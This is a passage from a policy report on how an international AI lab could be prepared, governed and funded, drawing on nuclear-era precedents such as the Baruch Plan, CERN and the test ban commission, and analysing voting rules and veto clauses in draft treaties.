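But a crisis might not create demand for a shared lab. The September appeal was partly a response to alarming incidents, and its signatories asked for testing, standards and verification. A worse incident might make them ask for the same things more forcefully, or for a halt to development. A shared lab would be a natural response if governments concluded that companies could not be trusted to build AGI, or if an ally suddenly lost access to the best models. People preparing a charter should say which kind of crisis it is meant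 for, because a text written for one kind may be useless in another.

The G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China, may be the most likely venue for a broad agreement. Stanciuc reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help other middle powers, which increasingly see the need to cooperate. Britain has also begun working with individual partners. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a November agreement to cooperate more closely on computing, defence, AI security and international governance. Through such agreements, two countries can share computers and security work without creating a jointly owned lab.

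### What middle powers could do instead

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have money and technical skill but far smaller AI industries than the US and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match either superpower on its own, and that no coalition of them can match American spending. Private investment in AI in the US was about $286 billion in 2025. EFAI's initial funding, which has to last five years, is less than 0.5% of that. Brookings still thinks middle powers can preserve real freedom of choice if they act together.

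*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) bases a strategy on two uncertainties, how fast the best AI improves and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. These produce four scenarios. The worst for most countries is probably fast progress with a large gap, because the US then has both a reason to restrict its best models and the ability to do so.

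According to this analysis, the safest investment is leverage over the AI supply chain, which a country could gain, for example, by making equipment that chip factories need. Such leverage is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones. Countries should keep their options open where the right choice is unclear, but waiting for certainty can also do harm. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not bet on semiconductors in the early 1980s.

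The case for a middle-power lab looks less robust. If open models are nearly as good as the best ones, the lab's members can already use them. If open models are far behind because performance depends on enormous computing power, the lab can't afford to catch up. Such a lab makes most sense if a new method could substitute for scale, as EFAI is betting.

Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic. They think middle powers might reach the frontier, or even pass it, by sharing the cost of pre-training, the large first stage of building a model, and concentrating their research where matching the leaders' scale matters less. They also see an unmet demand for reliable AI, because valuable industries want control over their tools before they use them widely. Countries with strong data protection and courts might be well placed to meet that demand. The disagreement with Brookings is partly about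 whether money decides who leads. Middle powers can test this fairly cheaply with a small lab, but they would lose much more if they gave up investing in leverage to pay for a large one.

Leverage and a shared lab can also support each other. Allies' control over chip equipment might win them seats in Forethought's project, and it could also secure their continued access to American models. A draft charter would help with the seats by spelling out what they should include, but it would do little to secure access.

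A lab that required exclusive loyalty would have trouble with countries that want to deal with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan signed the September appeal and has joined both the US-led Pax Silica initiative and WAICO, China's AI organisation. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, Kazakhstan needs technology from both countries and wants a say in the rules. A charter that cut off trade with countries not bound by its rules might push some of these governments away, although most of them have little computing power to contribute.

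### Who pays for the preparation

Private donors pay for much of the work on governing AI in advance. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for projects on how middle powers can help make AI safe, with most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* predicts that the first AI systems to surpass humans at AI research will almost certainly come from the US or China. It says middle powers should build leverage, use it to make AI safer, and help the great powers coordinate. A charter for a US-China lab might fit the last of these aims, but its drafters would be competing for the money with people who want to improve testing or verify agreements.

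Preparing a lab takes little money, which weakens the complaint that it wastes resources. The whole Astralis fund is less than 1% of EFAI's starting funds, and one modest grant could pay a few researchers to draft a charter. People who understand both treaties and AI are probably scarcer than money, and they could be designing an inspection agency instead.

Donors also change their minds. The Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* offered research funding in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed to applicants in January 2026. The organisation still expected to give more to the field that year, but it moved staff towards finding neglected projects itself and had not decided when to invite applications again. Such funding suits a single paper better than a preparatory commission, which needs a steady income.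 A foundation also cannot buy an agreed draft text, because only officials can say what their governments would accept.

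## Do institutions designed before they are needed get used?

Three cases from nuclear history show that early designs can turn out very differently. In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with a detailed plan for an international atomic authority, but the authority was never created. CERN went from a vague speech to a permanent organisation in under five years, largely because a temporary body did much of the work before the founding treaty took effect. The commission preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty has spent three decades building and running a worldwide monitoring network, although the treaty is still not in force.

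### The atomic authority of 1946

A few people were thinking about how to control the bomb before it existed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to open talks with the Soviet Union on controlling atomic energy. Bohr's memorandum didn't explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing weapons, and it mainly led Roosevelt to suspect that Bohr might be a security risk. In September 1944, two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, proposed international inspections. In November 1945, Bush added that control should come in stages, with the US giving up its bombs in the last one. Later American plans kept the idea of stages.

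Nobody designed an institution in detail until after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which chose five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency, and their leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer. They finished in just over seven weeks. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

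The consultants doubted that a ban backed by inspectors would work. They thought good scientists would not want to spend their careers as police, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run every plant capable of making bomb material and do its own research. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence. It would be a violation for anyone else to open a uranium mine or a separation plant, so nobody would have to prove what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a lead by seizing those on its own soil.

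The 1946 report was a paper design that explained the Authority's work in detail but said little about how members would govern it. The consultants deliberately left the charter unwritten because they thought it premature to settle questions of organisation before other countries had joined the discussion. They called their remarks on the subject "merely by way of preface". Forethought's draft, by contrast, sets voting shares to the nearest percent.

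The US government used this paper almost at once. The State Department published it in March as a basis for discussion, and by June it was the core of the official American proposal. This supports part of the case for drafting early, because a government with little time adopted the text that was available. But the consultants wrote the text in only seven weeks, after the crisis had begun. They could already draw on two years of thinking among scientists and had access to people who understood the technology.

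They also lost control of the plan. President Truman gave the job of presenting it to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, and Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Baruch wanted to remove the veto that the UN Charter gave each of the Security Council's five permanent members over such punishments. His version also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

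Baruch's plan also required a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, before the US had given up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the US could learn what the Soviet Union had and then walk away. Baruch was only partly responsible for the imbalance. The letter that Acheson's committee attached to the original report had already put raw materials first and left open when the US would stop making bombs.

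The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would stay. The US would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, where the Soviet Union held the veto that Baruch wanted to limit. The commission went on producing reports, and the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in 1948. By the time the talks stopped in November 1949, the Soviet Union had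 tested its first bomb.

A better text would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Critics at the time, including Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace, pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including with war, whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had antagonized the Soviet delegation over a clause of little practical value. But dropping the clause would not have solved the harder problem that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the US would have exposed secrets the Soviet Union relied on for its safety. The US, meanwhile, had sent most of its army home and was counting on the bomb to defend Europe.

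Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* fit this view. Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The two sides' interests decided the outcome, and the plan's design mainly affected what they argued about.

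Some of the thinking reappeared in the IAEA, founded in 1957, which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects it but does not own the world's uranium or its dangerous plants. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the lesson for AI that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. This is a fair reading of the nuclear record, but the IAEA was a weaker body that came eleven years after the failed plan, when three countries had already built bombs. That is little comfort to anyone who thinks the first few years of AGI will be decisive.

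### How CERN started work before it legally existed

Although the talks failed, the scientists who came to the UN commission as experts met one another daily and learned to work with diplomats. According to *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961), some of them soon noticed they could use these skills to get equipment for European physics. Kowarski was one of these scientists and later ran part of the provisional CERN, so his account is well informed but hardly neutral.

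The first public proposal for what became CERN came in December 1949, at a conference on European culture in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy agency, read out a message in which the physicist Louis de Broglie suggested a shared research institution with more money than any one country could provide. De Broglie didn't mention nuclear physics and declined to sketch a plan. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi brought a resolution to the general conference of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, in Florence. The resolution authorised UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories by surveying needs, costs and possible sites. It didn't name a field of research either.

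These texts were much vaguer than the Acheson-Lilienthal report, yet they led to a working laboratory. The design came later, from a small group that Pierre Auger, UNESCO's head of natural sciences, assembled with about $10,000 from Italy, France and Belgium. Governments would normally have appointed official experts to such a group, but Auger chose physicists who served in a personal capacity, while making sure they knew what their governments were likely to think. In 1951 the group proposed building an accelerator "second to none in the world", along with a smaller, more conventional one that could start experiments sooner. It also suggested a cheap provisional organisation to do the planning. When government delegates first met that December, they had a complete agenda.

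Eleven governments signed an agreement in Geneva on 15 February 1952 to create a council that could plan a laboratory but was not authorised to build anything (Tractatenblad, *Overeenkomst houdende de instelling van een Raad van vertegenwoordigers van Europese Staten*, 1952). The council could study the legal and financial problems, do theoretical research and use equipment that members lent it. It could also appoint a secretary and study groups and spend whatever its members had pledged. It had to give governments a draft of the treaty that would found the permanent organisation.

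Two clauses let the council start quickly. The agreement took effect once five countries had fully committed and the pledges reached $100,000. A government that had signed and promised a contribution could also take part in all the council's work while its parliament was still considering ratification. The necessary ratifications took less than three months, which Kowarski attributes to how little money was at stake. Britain remained an observer and made a "gift" instead of a contribution, but behaved much like a member.

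The council first met in May 1952 and chose Geneva as the site that October. By then, physicists at the Brookhaven laboratory in the US had invented a better way of focusing a particle beam, and CERN's team had switched its plans for the large accelerator from a machine of at least 10 billion electronvolts, a measure of the energy it gives to particles, to one of 20 to 30 billion. A paper design finished in 1951 would have described the wrong machine, but a small staff with some freedom could redesign it within months.

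CERN's provisional agreement was due to expire after 18 months, in autumn 1953, so its members extended it that June. According to CERN's archives, nine countries signed the permanent convention on 1 July and three more said they would sign. It took effect on 29 September 1954, after enough of the twelve countries had ratified it.

In the fifteen months between signature and entry into force, the council was already creating a laboratory, although on paper it still supervised a few planning groups scattered around Europe. Scientists left secure jobs for Geneva on the strength of a "moral commitment". Workers began digging on 17 May 1954, four months before the permanent organisation existed. Kowarski acknowledged that the work would have been a waste of money if ratification had failed. By the end of this period, the provisional CERN had 120 staff and had spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs,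 under 3% of the 130 million that its planners expected the first seven years to cost.

When the convention took effect, the provisional council's property was also left without an owner, and the new council did not meet for another eight days. Until then, Edoardo Amaldi, the secretary general, was solely responsible for everything on the new organisation's behalf. The gap was harmless because the property consisted of some drawings, workshops and an excavation.

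How much of this success came from design is disputed. Seifert argues in an essay that American interests contributed much more to it than de Broglie's speech. In this account, the US wanted West Germany tied into Western Europe, and a laboratory without reactors might slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Amaldi then did the patient work of persuading governments. Seifert acknowledges that the essay is loosely sourced, so its claims about American motives need caution. But Kowarski confirms one part of it, that the founders chose high-energy physics because it was close enough to atomic energy to attract money and far enough from uranium fission to avoid military secrecy.

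*Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier 2024) concludes that CERN grew out of such unusual historical conditions that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. The postwar conditions were unusual, but they don't explain why governments agreed to CERN and not to other European projects of the time. The subject, the size of the machine and the low cost of the first step were all choices, and each made it easier for governments to agree. An AI lab can copy the cheap first step, but it will have more trouble finding a subject with so little military value.

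### The test ban commission

The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is probably the best example of a design developed before it was politically possible to adopt it. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could detect nuclear tests by sharing data from earthquake sensors. The group ran worldwide trials of data exchange in 1984 and 1991. Negotiations on the treaty began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended, and the group started a third trial while the negotiations were under way.

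Eighteen years of technical work had not persuaded governments to ban nuclear testing. But once they wanted a ban, they agreed on a monitoring network in under three years, because many of their own scientists had already helped build and test one. The early design shaped what the institution would do, but governments' interests determined whether and when it would exist. The experts had also worked on the part of the treaty least likely to go out of date, since underground explosions produced much the same seismic signals in 1996 as in 1976.

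The political clauses had no such preparation, and one of them has kept the treaty out of force even though governments had settled the whole text. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. India refused to sign, the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

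In November 1996, the countries that had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty created a preparatory commission in Vienna. The treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect, so the commission had good reason to start building immediately. The plan calls for 337 facilities that detect vibrations in the ground, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the oceans, or radioactive particles and gases. About nine-tenths of them were operating by 2023. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, including the first in 2006, when the network was far from complete.

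| | CERN's provisional council | The test ban's preparatory commission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A separate short agreement | A resolution of the countries that had signed the treaty |
| Main work before the treaty took effect | Chose a site, designed two accelerators, hired staff and began excavation | Builds and runs monitoring stations, sends members the data and practises inspections |
| Main limit on its powers | Could not commit members to paying for the laboratory | Cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test |
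| Planned end | After 18 months, which members then extended | When the treaty's members have held their first conference |
| Time until the treaty took effect | Two years and seven months | Still waiting after thirty years |

Members have kept paying partly because the commission gives them useful data every day, whether or not the treaty is in force. Some use the data for tsunami warnings. The US continued to help fund the commission after the Senate's vote. A preparatory commission for an AI lab would need to provide a similar service, such as testing models for its members. Otherwise, it would depend on governments' patience with a project that might never happen.

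Thirty years after the commission was created, the treaty is still not in force. The commission's success might reduce the pressure to ratify, since countries already get most of the monitoring. Nobody can tell how strong this effect is, but the founders of a preparatory body for AI should consider what happens if members are content to leave it provisional.

### Legal ways to begin early

A treaty normally binds a country only after its government has ratified it, which in many countries requires parliament's approval. Both CERN and the test ban commission avoided this wait by starting their early work under a smaller instrument. CERN used a separate treaty that was easier to adopt, while the test ban countries used a founding resolution that needed no ratification. The resolution gave the commission the standing of an international organisation, so it could sign contracts and hire staff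 in its own name.

Such a body also needs an agreement with its host country, which usually protects its premises and files from searches and its staff from lawsuits over their official work. Austria signed one with the test ban commission in 1997, and the commission makes further agreements with countries that have monitoring stations. CERN's provisional council had only its members' promise of legal personality and whatever help their existing laws allowed. When opposition grew in Geneva, its supporters also had to win a referendum, which they did with over 70% of the vote.

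Provisional application is a third tool. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries can agree to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it takes effect. A country can normally stop by telling the others that it doesn't intend to join the treaty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar treaty on tariffs, operated this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Intelsat's interim agreements were simpler still, because they took full effect on signature.

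Provisional application can commit a country to more than its parliament expects. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia fought the decision in court for years. The test ban treaty has no clause on provisional application, so its signatories built the monitoring system without bringing the ban into force.

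For an AI lab, it probably makes sense to apply the clauses on secrecy, staff vetting and emergency shutdown early, because members would need them before the lab had anything dangerous. Clauses on profits and permanent voting shares could wait for ratification. Parliaments would have good reason to object if ministers used provisional application to commit them to a training run costing billions.

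### Designs that history forgets

CERN and the test ban network are famous partly because they worked. Failed designs are less well documented, so a researcher looking for precedents will find successes more easily than failures. Suppose governments and scholars draft 100 institutions and only 5 are created. If historians write about all 5 successes but only 5 of the 95 failures, a reader will find 10 cases and conclude that half of all designs get used, when the true figure is one in twenty.

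*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements for lessons about AI: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of weapons and related technology. Studying these cases is a reasonable way to learn how inspections work or why enforcement fails, but it can't show how often a proposal becomes an institution, because governments had concluded an agreement in every case.

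Even these cases include abandoned designs. The second START treaty never took effect. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance, and in 1991 its members asked experts to find one. Ten years later the US rejected the resulting proposal, partly because it might expose companies' secrets and partly because a cheating country could still have hidden its work. Wasil and colleagues also mention that the chemical weapons organisation was modelled on the IAEA. The IAEA already worked, which suggests that an AI charter may have a better chance of being used if much of it comes from institutions that officials know.

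The European Defence Community is a useful comparison with CERN because it was planned at the same time and five of its six members also helped to found CERN. The six signed a treaty in May 1952 to merge their armies under a common authority, and an interim committee began preparing for it. France's parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954, a month before CERN's convention took effect. So an agreed text and a preparatory body were not enough when the plan required governments to give up control of something vital to their security. In that respect, Forethought's US-led project looks more like the defence community than like CERN.

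A failed plan can still be useful in ways that are hard to measure. In 1948 governments agreed on a charter for an International Trade Organization and set up an interim commission to prepare for it. The US never ratified the charter and the organisation never opened, but the commission's staff went on to serve as the secretariat of GATT for decades. The scientists who met at the UN Atomic Energy Commission went on to start CERN. In both cases, people who had worked on a failed plan went on to start or run another institution, which is an argument for spending some of the money on training officials and scientists together.

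### What a preparatory body for an AI lab could do

As a rough estimate, a preparatory body for CFG's €31.5 billion lab would need about €900 million if it spent the same share of the total as the provisional CERN did. EFAI, Europe's new lab, starts with slightly more than that. Its founders haven't given it this preparatory task, but like CERN in 1952, it already has members and promised money and still lacks a permanent legal form.

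Such a body could get security clearances for staff, negotiate for chips and revise the draft charter every year. Revising the charter may matter most, because CERN's team had to redesign its accelerator after one discovery, and AI developers change their methods far more often.

Kowarski thought CERN succeeded partly because its founders set out to build a particular, very large machine, which was more inspiring than a general wish to cooperate, and partly because technical experts helped plan it from the start. Involving experts early would be easier for an AI lab than choosing a similarly inspiring project. Its founders could promise to build the best model in the world, but many people who want a shared lab would prefer it to do something safer.

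Although CERN started building before it had its full legal powers, the body should not train a frontier model before it has its own. An unfinished excavation is worth far less to a member that changes its mind than a trained model would be. If ratification failed after the body had trained a powerful model, the members would have no agreed rule for deciding who owned the weights, and even eight days without a clear owner would be dangerous. The provisional agreement should therefore either forbid large training runs until the charter takes effect, or state who holds the weights, who can order their deletion and what happens to them if it never does.

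## Which voting rules allow quick decisions without giving one country control?

A shared lab's council has to act in time without letting its largest member decide everything. These aims conflict because each additional country whose consent the council needs can delay a decision. Designers have mostly chosen among four rules: one vote per country, votes in proportion to investment, unanimous agreement, or decisions by a technical body that take effect unless a member vetoes them.

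### One country, one vote

CERN has 25 member states with one vote each. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lets more than half of the members present and voting decide any matter for which it doesn't set a higher threshold. The council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) list the many important matters that do have a higher threshold.

| Votes needed | Number, with 25 members | Examples |
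|---|---|---|
| All members | 25 | Admitting a member, amending the convention |
| Two-thirds of all members | 17 | Appointing or dismissing the director-general, starting a new programme, setting the scale of contributions |
| Two-thirds of members voting | 17 if everyone votes | Adopting the budget |
| More than half of members voting | 13 if everyone votes | Everything else |

The second and third rows differ when countries abstain. If five countries abstain, 14 of the other 20 can adopt a budget, but appointing a director-general still takes 17 votes. A country that doesn't vote therefore helps block an appointment without openly opposing it.

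The rule gives small contributors a lot of formal power. In 2026, CERN is charging Germany 20.4% of the members' total contributions and Estonia 0.2%. The 17 countries that pay least together contribute 22.7%, but they could appoint a director-general whom the other eight opposed.

CERN gives its largest payers some protection through the Finance Committee, which examines the budget before the council votes. To recommend a budget, the committee needs the support of two-thirds of the countries voting, and those in favor must together pay 70% of the contributions of the countries present and 51% of all contributions (CERN, 2022). If every country attends, Germany can block a recommendation with the help of Britain, France or Italy, because each of these pairs pays more than 30% of the contributions. The block is temporary, because the council may vote on the budget anyway if the committee fails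 to recommend it a second time.

According to CERN's *Our Governance*, the council aims for near-unanimity even when a simple majority would be enough. It has good reason to, since a country that is regularly outvoted can give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year. Losing Germany would cost CERN a fifth of its members' contributions.

Giving each country one vote would suit a lab like EFAI, whose seven founders plan to publish their research, so a country that loses a vote can still use the results. Persuading the United States to accept one vote in nine would be much harder at a lab that it mostly funded and whose models could affect its security.

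CERN also lets members stay out of individual programmes. Members that stay out of a programme don't pay for it and usually can't vote on it, which keeps uninterested countries from slowing the others down. An AI lab could copy this for ordinary research. But a country that stayed out of a programme to build a dangerous model would still suffer if the model escaped, so it would have a fair claim to a vote on whether to build it.

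### Votes in proportion to investment

Weighted voting gives the largest investor a reason to join, but the details of the rules determine whether anyone else has power. Forethought's proposal is specific enough to test by reading its clauses literally and counting votes.

The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. In the summary, they would also need the support of six of the nine founders, but the draft treaty does not include this requirement.

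At the start, the founders may be the only countries with votes. The US would then have 52 of the 67 votes, or 77.6%, which is enough under the treaty text to make every major decision alone. Forethought describes the US as having 52% of the votes, too few for a major decision, but that figure is correct only if all the equity carries votes.

| Who holds votes | Total votes | US share | Can the US pass a major decision alone under the treaty text? |
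|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| The same, plus one more point sold to a country | 78 | 66.7% | Yes, with exactly two-thirds |
| Everyone, with all 23 points for sale sold to countries | 100 | 52% | No, it needs 14.7 more |

The US falls below two-thirds of the vote only when the voting equity exceeds 78 points. This might never happen, because companies can buy the equity on offer but don't get votes for it. If companies bought all 23 points, the voting equity would stay at 67 or 77 points, and the US would keep its two-thirds permanently.

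The US could also keep its share from falling. Major decisions include whether to turn away a willing investor, whether a non-member is in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty. While the US held two-thirds of the votes, it could reject countries whose purchases would take it below that level, or change the voting rule.

The clause could also mean that unsold equity counts toward the total. The US would then have 52 of 100 votes from the beginning, and the nine founders together would have 67, barely above the 66.7 needed. A proposal would fail if it lost any ally with more than a third of a vote, so if the eight allies had equal shares, each would have a veto. The treaty text doesn't say which total to use, so the rule could either let the US decide alone or require near-unanimity.

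Restoring the founder condition fixes most of this. The US would need the support of five of the other eight founders however much equity the lab had sold, and any four of them could together block a decision. The allies couldn't pass anything without the US either, because they would have only 15 votes.

Raising the threshold would be a poor substitute for a condition that counts founders, because such a condition stays the same as the shares change. Suppose the eight allies have equal shares of just under two points each. With only the founders voting, a 90% threshold would also require the US to find five allies. But once countries had bought all the equity, the same threshold would require 38 votes besides America's, so almost everyone would have to agree.

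The founder condition would make major decisions harder to pass after the lab grows than at the start, although those decisions would presumably be more consequential. With 100 votes in circulation, the US and five average allies would have about 61 and would need more than 5 further votes from the remaining founders or from newcomers.

### How often a member's vote matters

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of what later became the European Union from 1958 to 1972, but Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, notes that this vote could never change an outcome. Three countries had 4 votes each, two had 2, and Luxembourg had 1, with 12 votes needed to pass a proposal. The other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at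 which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Under Forethought's treaty text, all eight allies would also begin with votes that could not change the outcome of major decisions.

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members whose yes votes would pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail without its vote. A member's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

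If the founder condition is restored and only the founders vote, a major decision passes when the US and at least five of the other eight vote yes. There are 56 ways to choose five of those eight, 28 to choose six, 8 to choose seven and 1 to choose all eight. This makes 93 winning combinations, and the US is decisive in all of them.

An ally such as Canada is decisive only when the US and exactly four of the other seven allies vote yes. There are 35 ways to choose those four, so the eight allies are decisive 280 times in total. Including the US, the total is 373.

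| Member | Share of founders' votes | Times decisive | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.6% | 93 | 24.9% |
| Each other founder, on average | 2.8% | 35 | 9.4% |

Without the founder condition, the US would have 100% of the influence and every other country would have none. If the condition were restored, the US would have less than three times the influence of a country it had outspent by about 28 times, and American negotiators would probably object.

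The US would have less to complain about than the voting power index suggests, because no proposal can pass without its vote. It can therefore always stop a decision it dislikes, while an ally can do so only when the other countries are nearly evenly split. The index also leaves out who writes the proposals and who can reward countries for their support, both of which would favour the US.

Voting thresholds can change influence in ways negotiators may not expect. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has 191 members and usually needs half the votes, but it requires 85% for some important decisions. The US, with about a sixth of the votes, can block these by itself. Yet earlier research that Petróczy reviews found that the US's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting influence, falls steeply as the threshold rises. A high threshold gives many other members the power to block as well, and the same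 research found that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. Petróczy calculates that members' influence most closely matches their vote shares at a threshold of 58% or 59%. This result depends on how the IMF's votes are distributed, so a lab's drafters would have to repeat the calculation for their own distribution.

They should also try more than one index. Suppose one member holds 20% of the votes, 100 equal members share the rest, and half the votes are enough to win. Petróczy calculates a Banzhaf index of 74% for the large member. Its Shapley–Shubik index is only 25%. That index measures how often a member's votes would make a coalition large enough to win if members joined in random order. The Banzhaf figure is so high because it is calculated as if each small member voted by tossing a coin, so their votes mostly cancel out and leave the large member to decide.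 A lab that sold equity to a hundred small countries might therefore strengthen its biggest investor, unless the small countries organised and voted together.

### The cost of requiring everyone to agree

Consensus protects every member from being outvoted. At CERN, a proposal passes by consensus, without a vote, when members generally support it and none objects. Unanimity is slightly stricter because every member has to say yes.

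Under a unanimity rule, the chance of passing a proposal falls quickly as the number of members grows. Suppose each of nine countries has a 90% chance of supporting a sensible proposal, and they decide independently. All nine would agree 39% of the time (0.9⁹), while at least six would agree 99% of the time. Under the same assumptions, CERN's 25 members would reach unanimity only 7% of the time.

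| Rule for a nine-member lab | Smallest group that can block | Chance of passing if each member is 90% likely to agree | Chance if each is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | Five members | 99.9% | 90% |
| Six of nine | Four members | 99% | 73% |
| The US and five of the other eight | The US, or any four others | 90% | 56% |
| All nine | Any one member | 39% | 4% |

The third row shows Forethought's rule with the founder condition restored. Popular proposals pass about 90% of the time, which is almost exactly the chance that the US agrees, so the American veto causes nearly all of the failures. Allies become a serious obstacle only when a proposal is controversial.

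But governments don't decide independently. They read the same test results, belong to the same alliances and watch each other. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union (2023)* treats governments' preferences as similar, because support from some countries makes support from others more likely. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* also calls the assumption of independent voters questionable for many real voting systems.

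Under unanimity, 90% of proposals would pass if all nine countries always reached the same view, but only 10% would pass if each country objected to a different tenth of them. The 39% figure is therefore useful mainly for showing how much each additional veto can reduce the chance of approval. Consensus works best among members with similar interests, so it suits CERN better than a lab shared by the US and China.

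Alliances also change who can block a decision. Forethought's eight allied founders are four Five Eyes countries and four from the chip supply chain. If each group voted together, either could stop a major decision. Major decisions would then need agreement from the US and both groups, even though the charter requires only six of the nine countries. Drafters should test their thresholds against likely alliances as well as every possible combination of countries.

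### A technical body that acts unless someone objects

Council members may be slow because they are busy, undecided or waiting for instructions. A charter can reduce this delay by letting experts act first and treating governments as consenting unless they object.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a structure that a shared lab could use. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the US and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. The director-general would lead the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the technical rules.

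The Executive Council makes new decisions by consensus, so if its two member countries disagree, nothing changes. They can also delegate powers to the technical body, but each country can veto that body's decisions. Other countries may join the discussions by invitation. The council can expand, though the draft aims to keep the number of countries that must approve a change small. Under the same assumption that each member independently approves a proposal 90% of the time, two members would both approve 81% of the time, and five would all approve 59% of the time.

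Giving each member a veto can let more decisions through than requiring unanimous approval, even though one member can block a decision under either rule, because a government that uses its veto has to object openly and explain itself to the others. Suppose each of nine members independently dislikes a tenth of the technical body's decisions but vetoes only half of those. Then 63% of the decisions would survive, compared with 39% if every member had to approve each one. Under the veto rule, the technical body's decisions also take effect while governments are still considering them.

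Vetoes are more dangerous when a government objects to having its own work stopped. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either can refuse. If monitoring then reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause.

Read literally, the general veto also covers an order to pause training. If the technical body had safety concerns about an American run, the US could veto the pause and continue training. The agreement requires two countries' consent to start a run but may let one of them continue it alone. This is probably unintended, and one sentence excluding safety pauses from the veto would fix it.

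Money could also give one country a veto that the charter doesn't mention. The Executive Council adopts the budget by consensus, and the draft doesn't say what happens if it can't agree. A country that couldn't veto a safety pause might still refuse to fund the inspectors. A charter could avoid this by keeping the previous year's budget in force until members approved a new one.

### What happens when members cannot agree

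The draft agreement at least specifies that a failed vote changes nothing. For an AI lab, this could mean that a training run already under way continues, but if every stage of the run needs fresh approval, a deadlock stops it.

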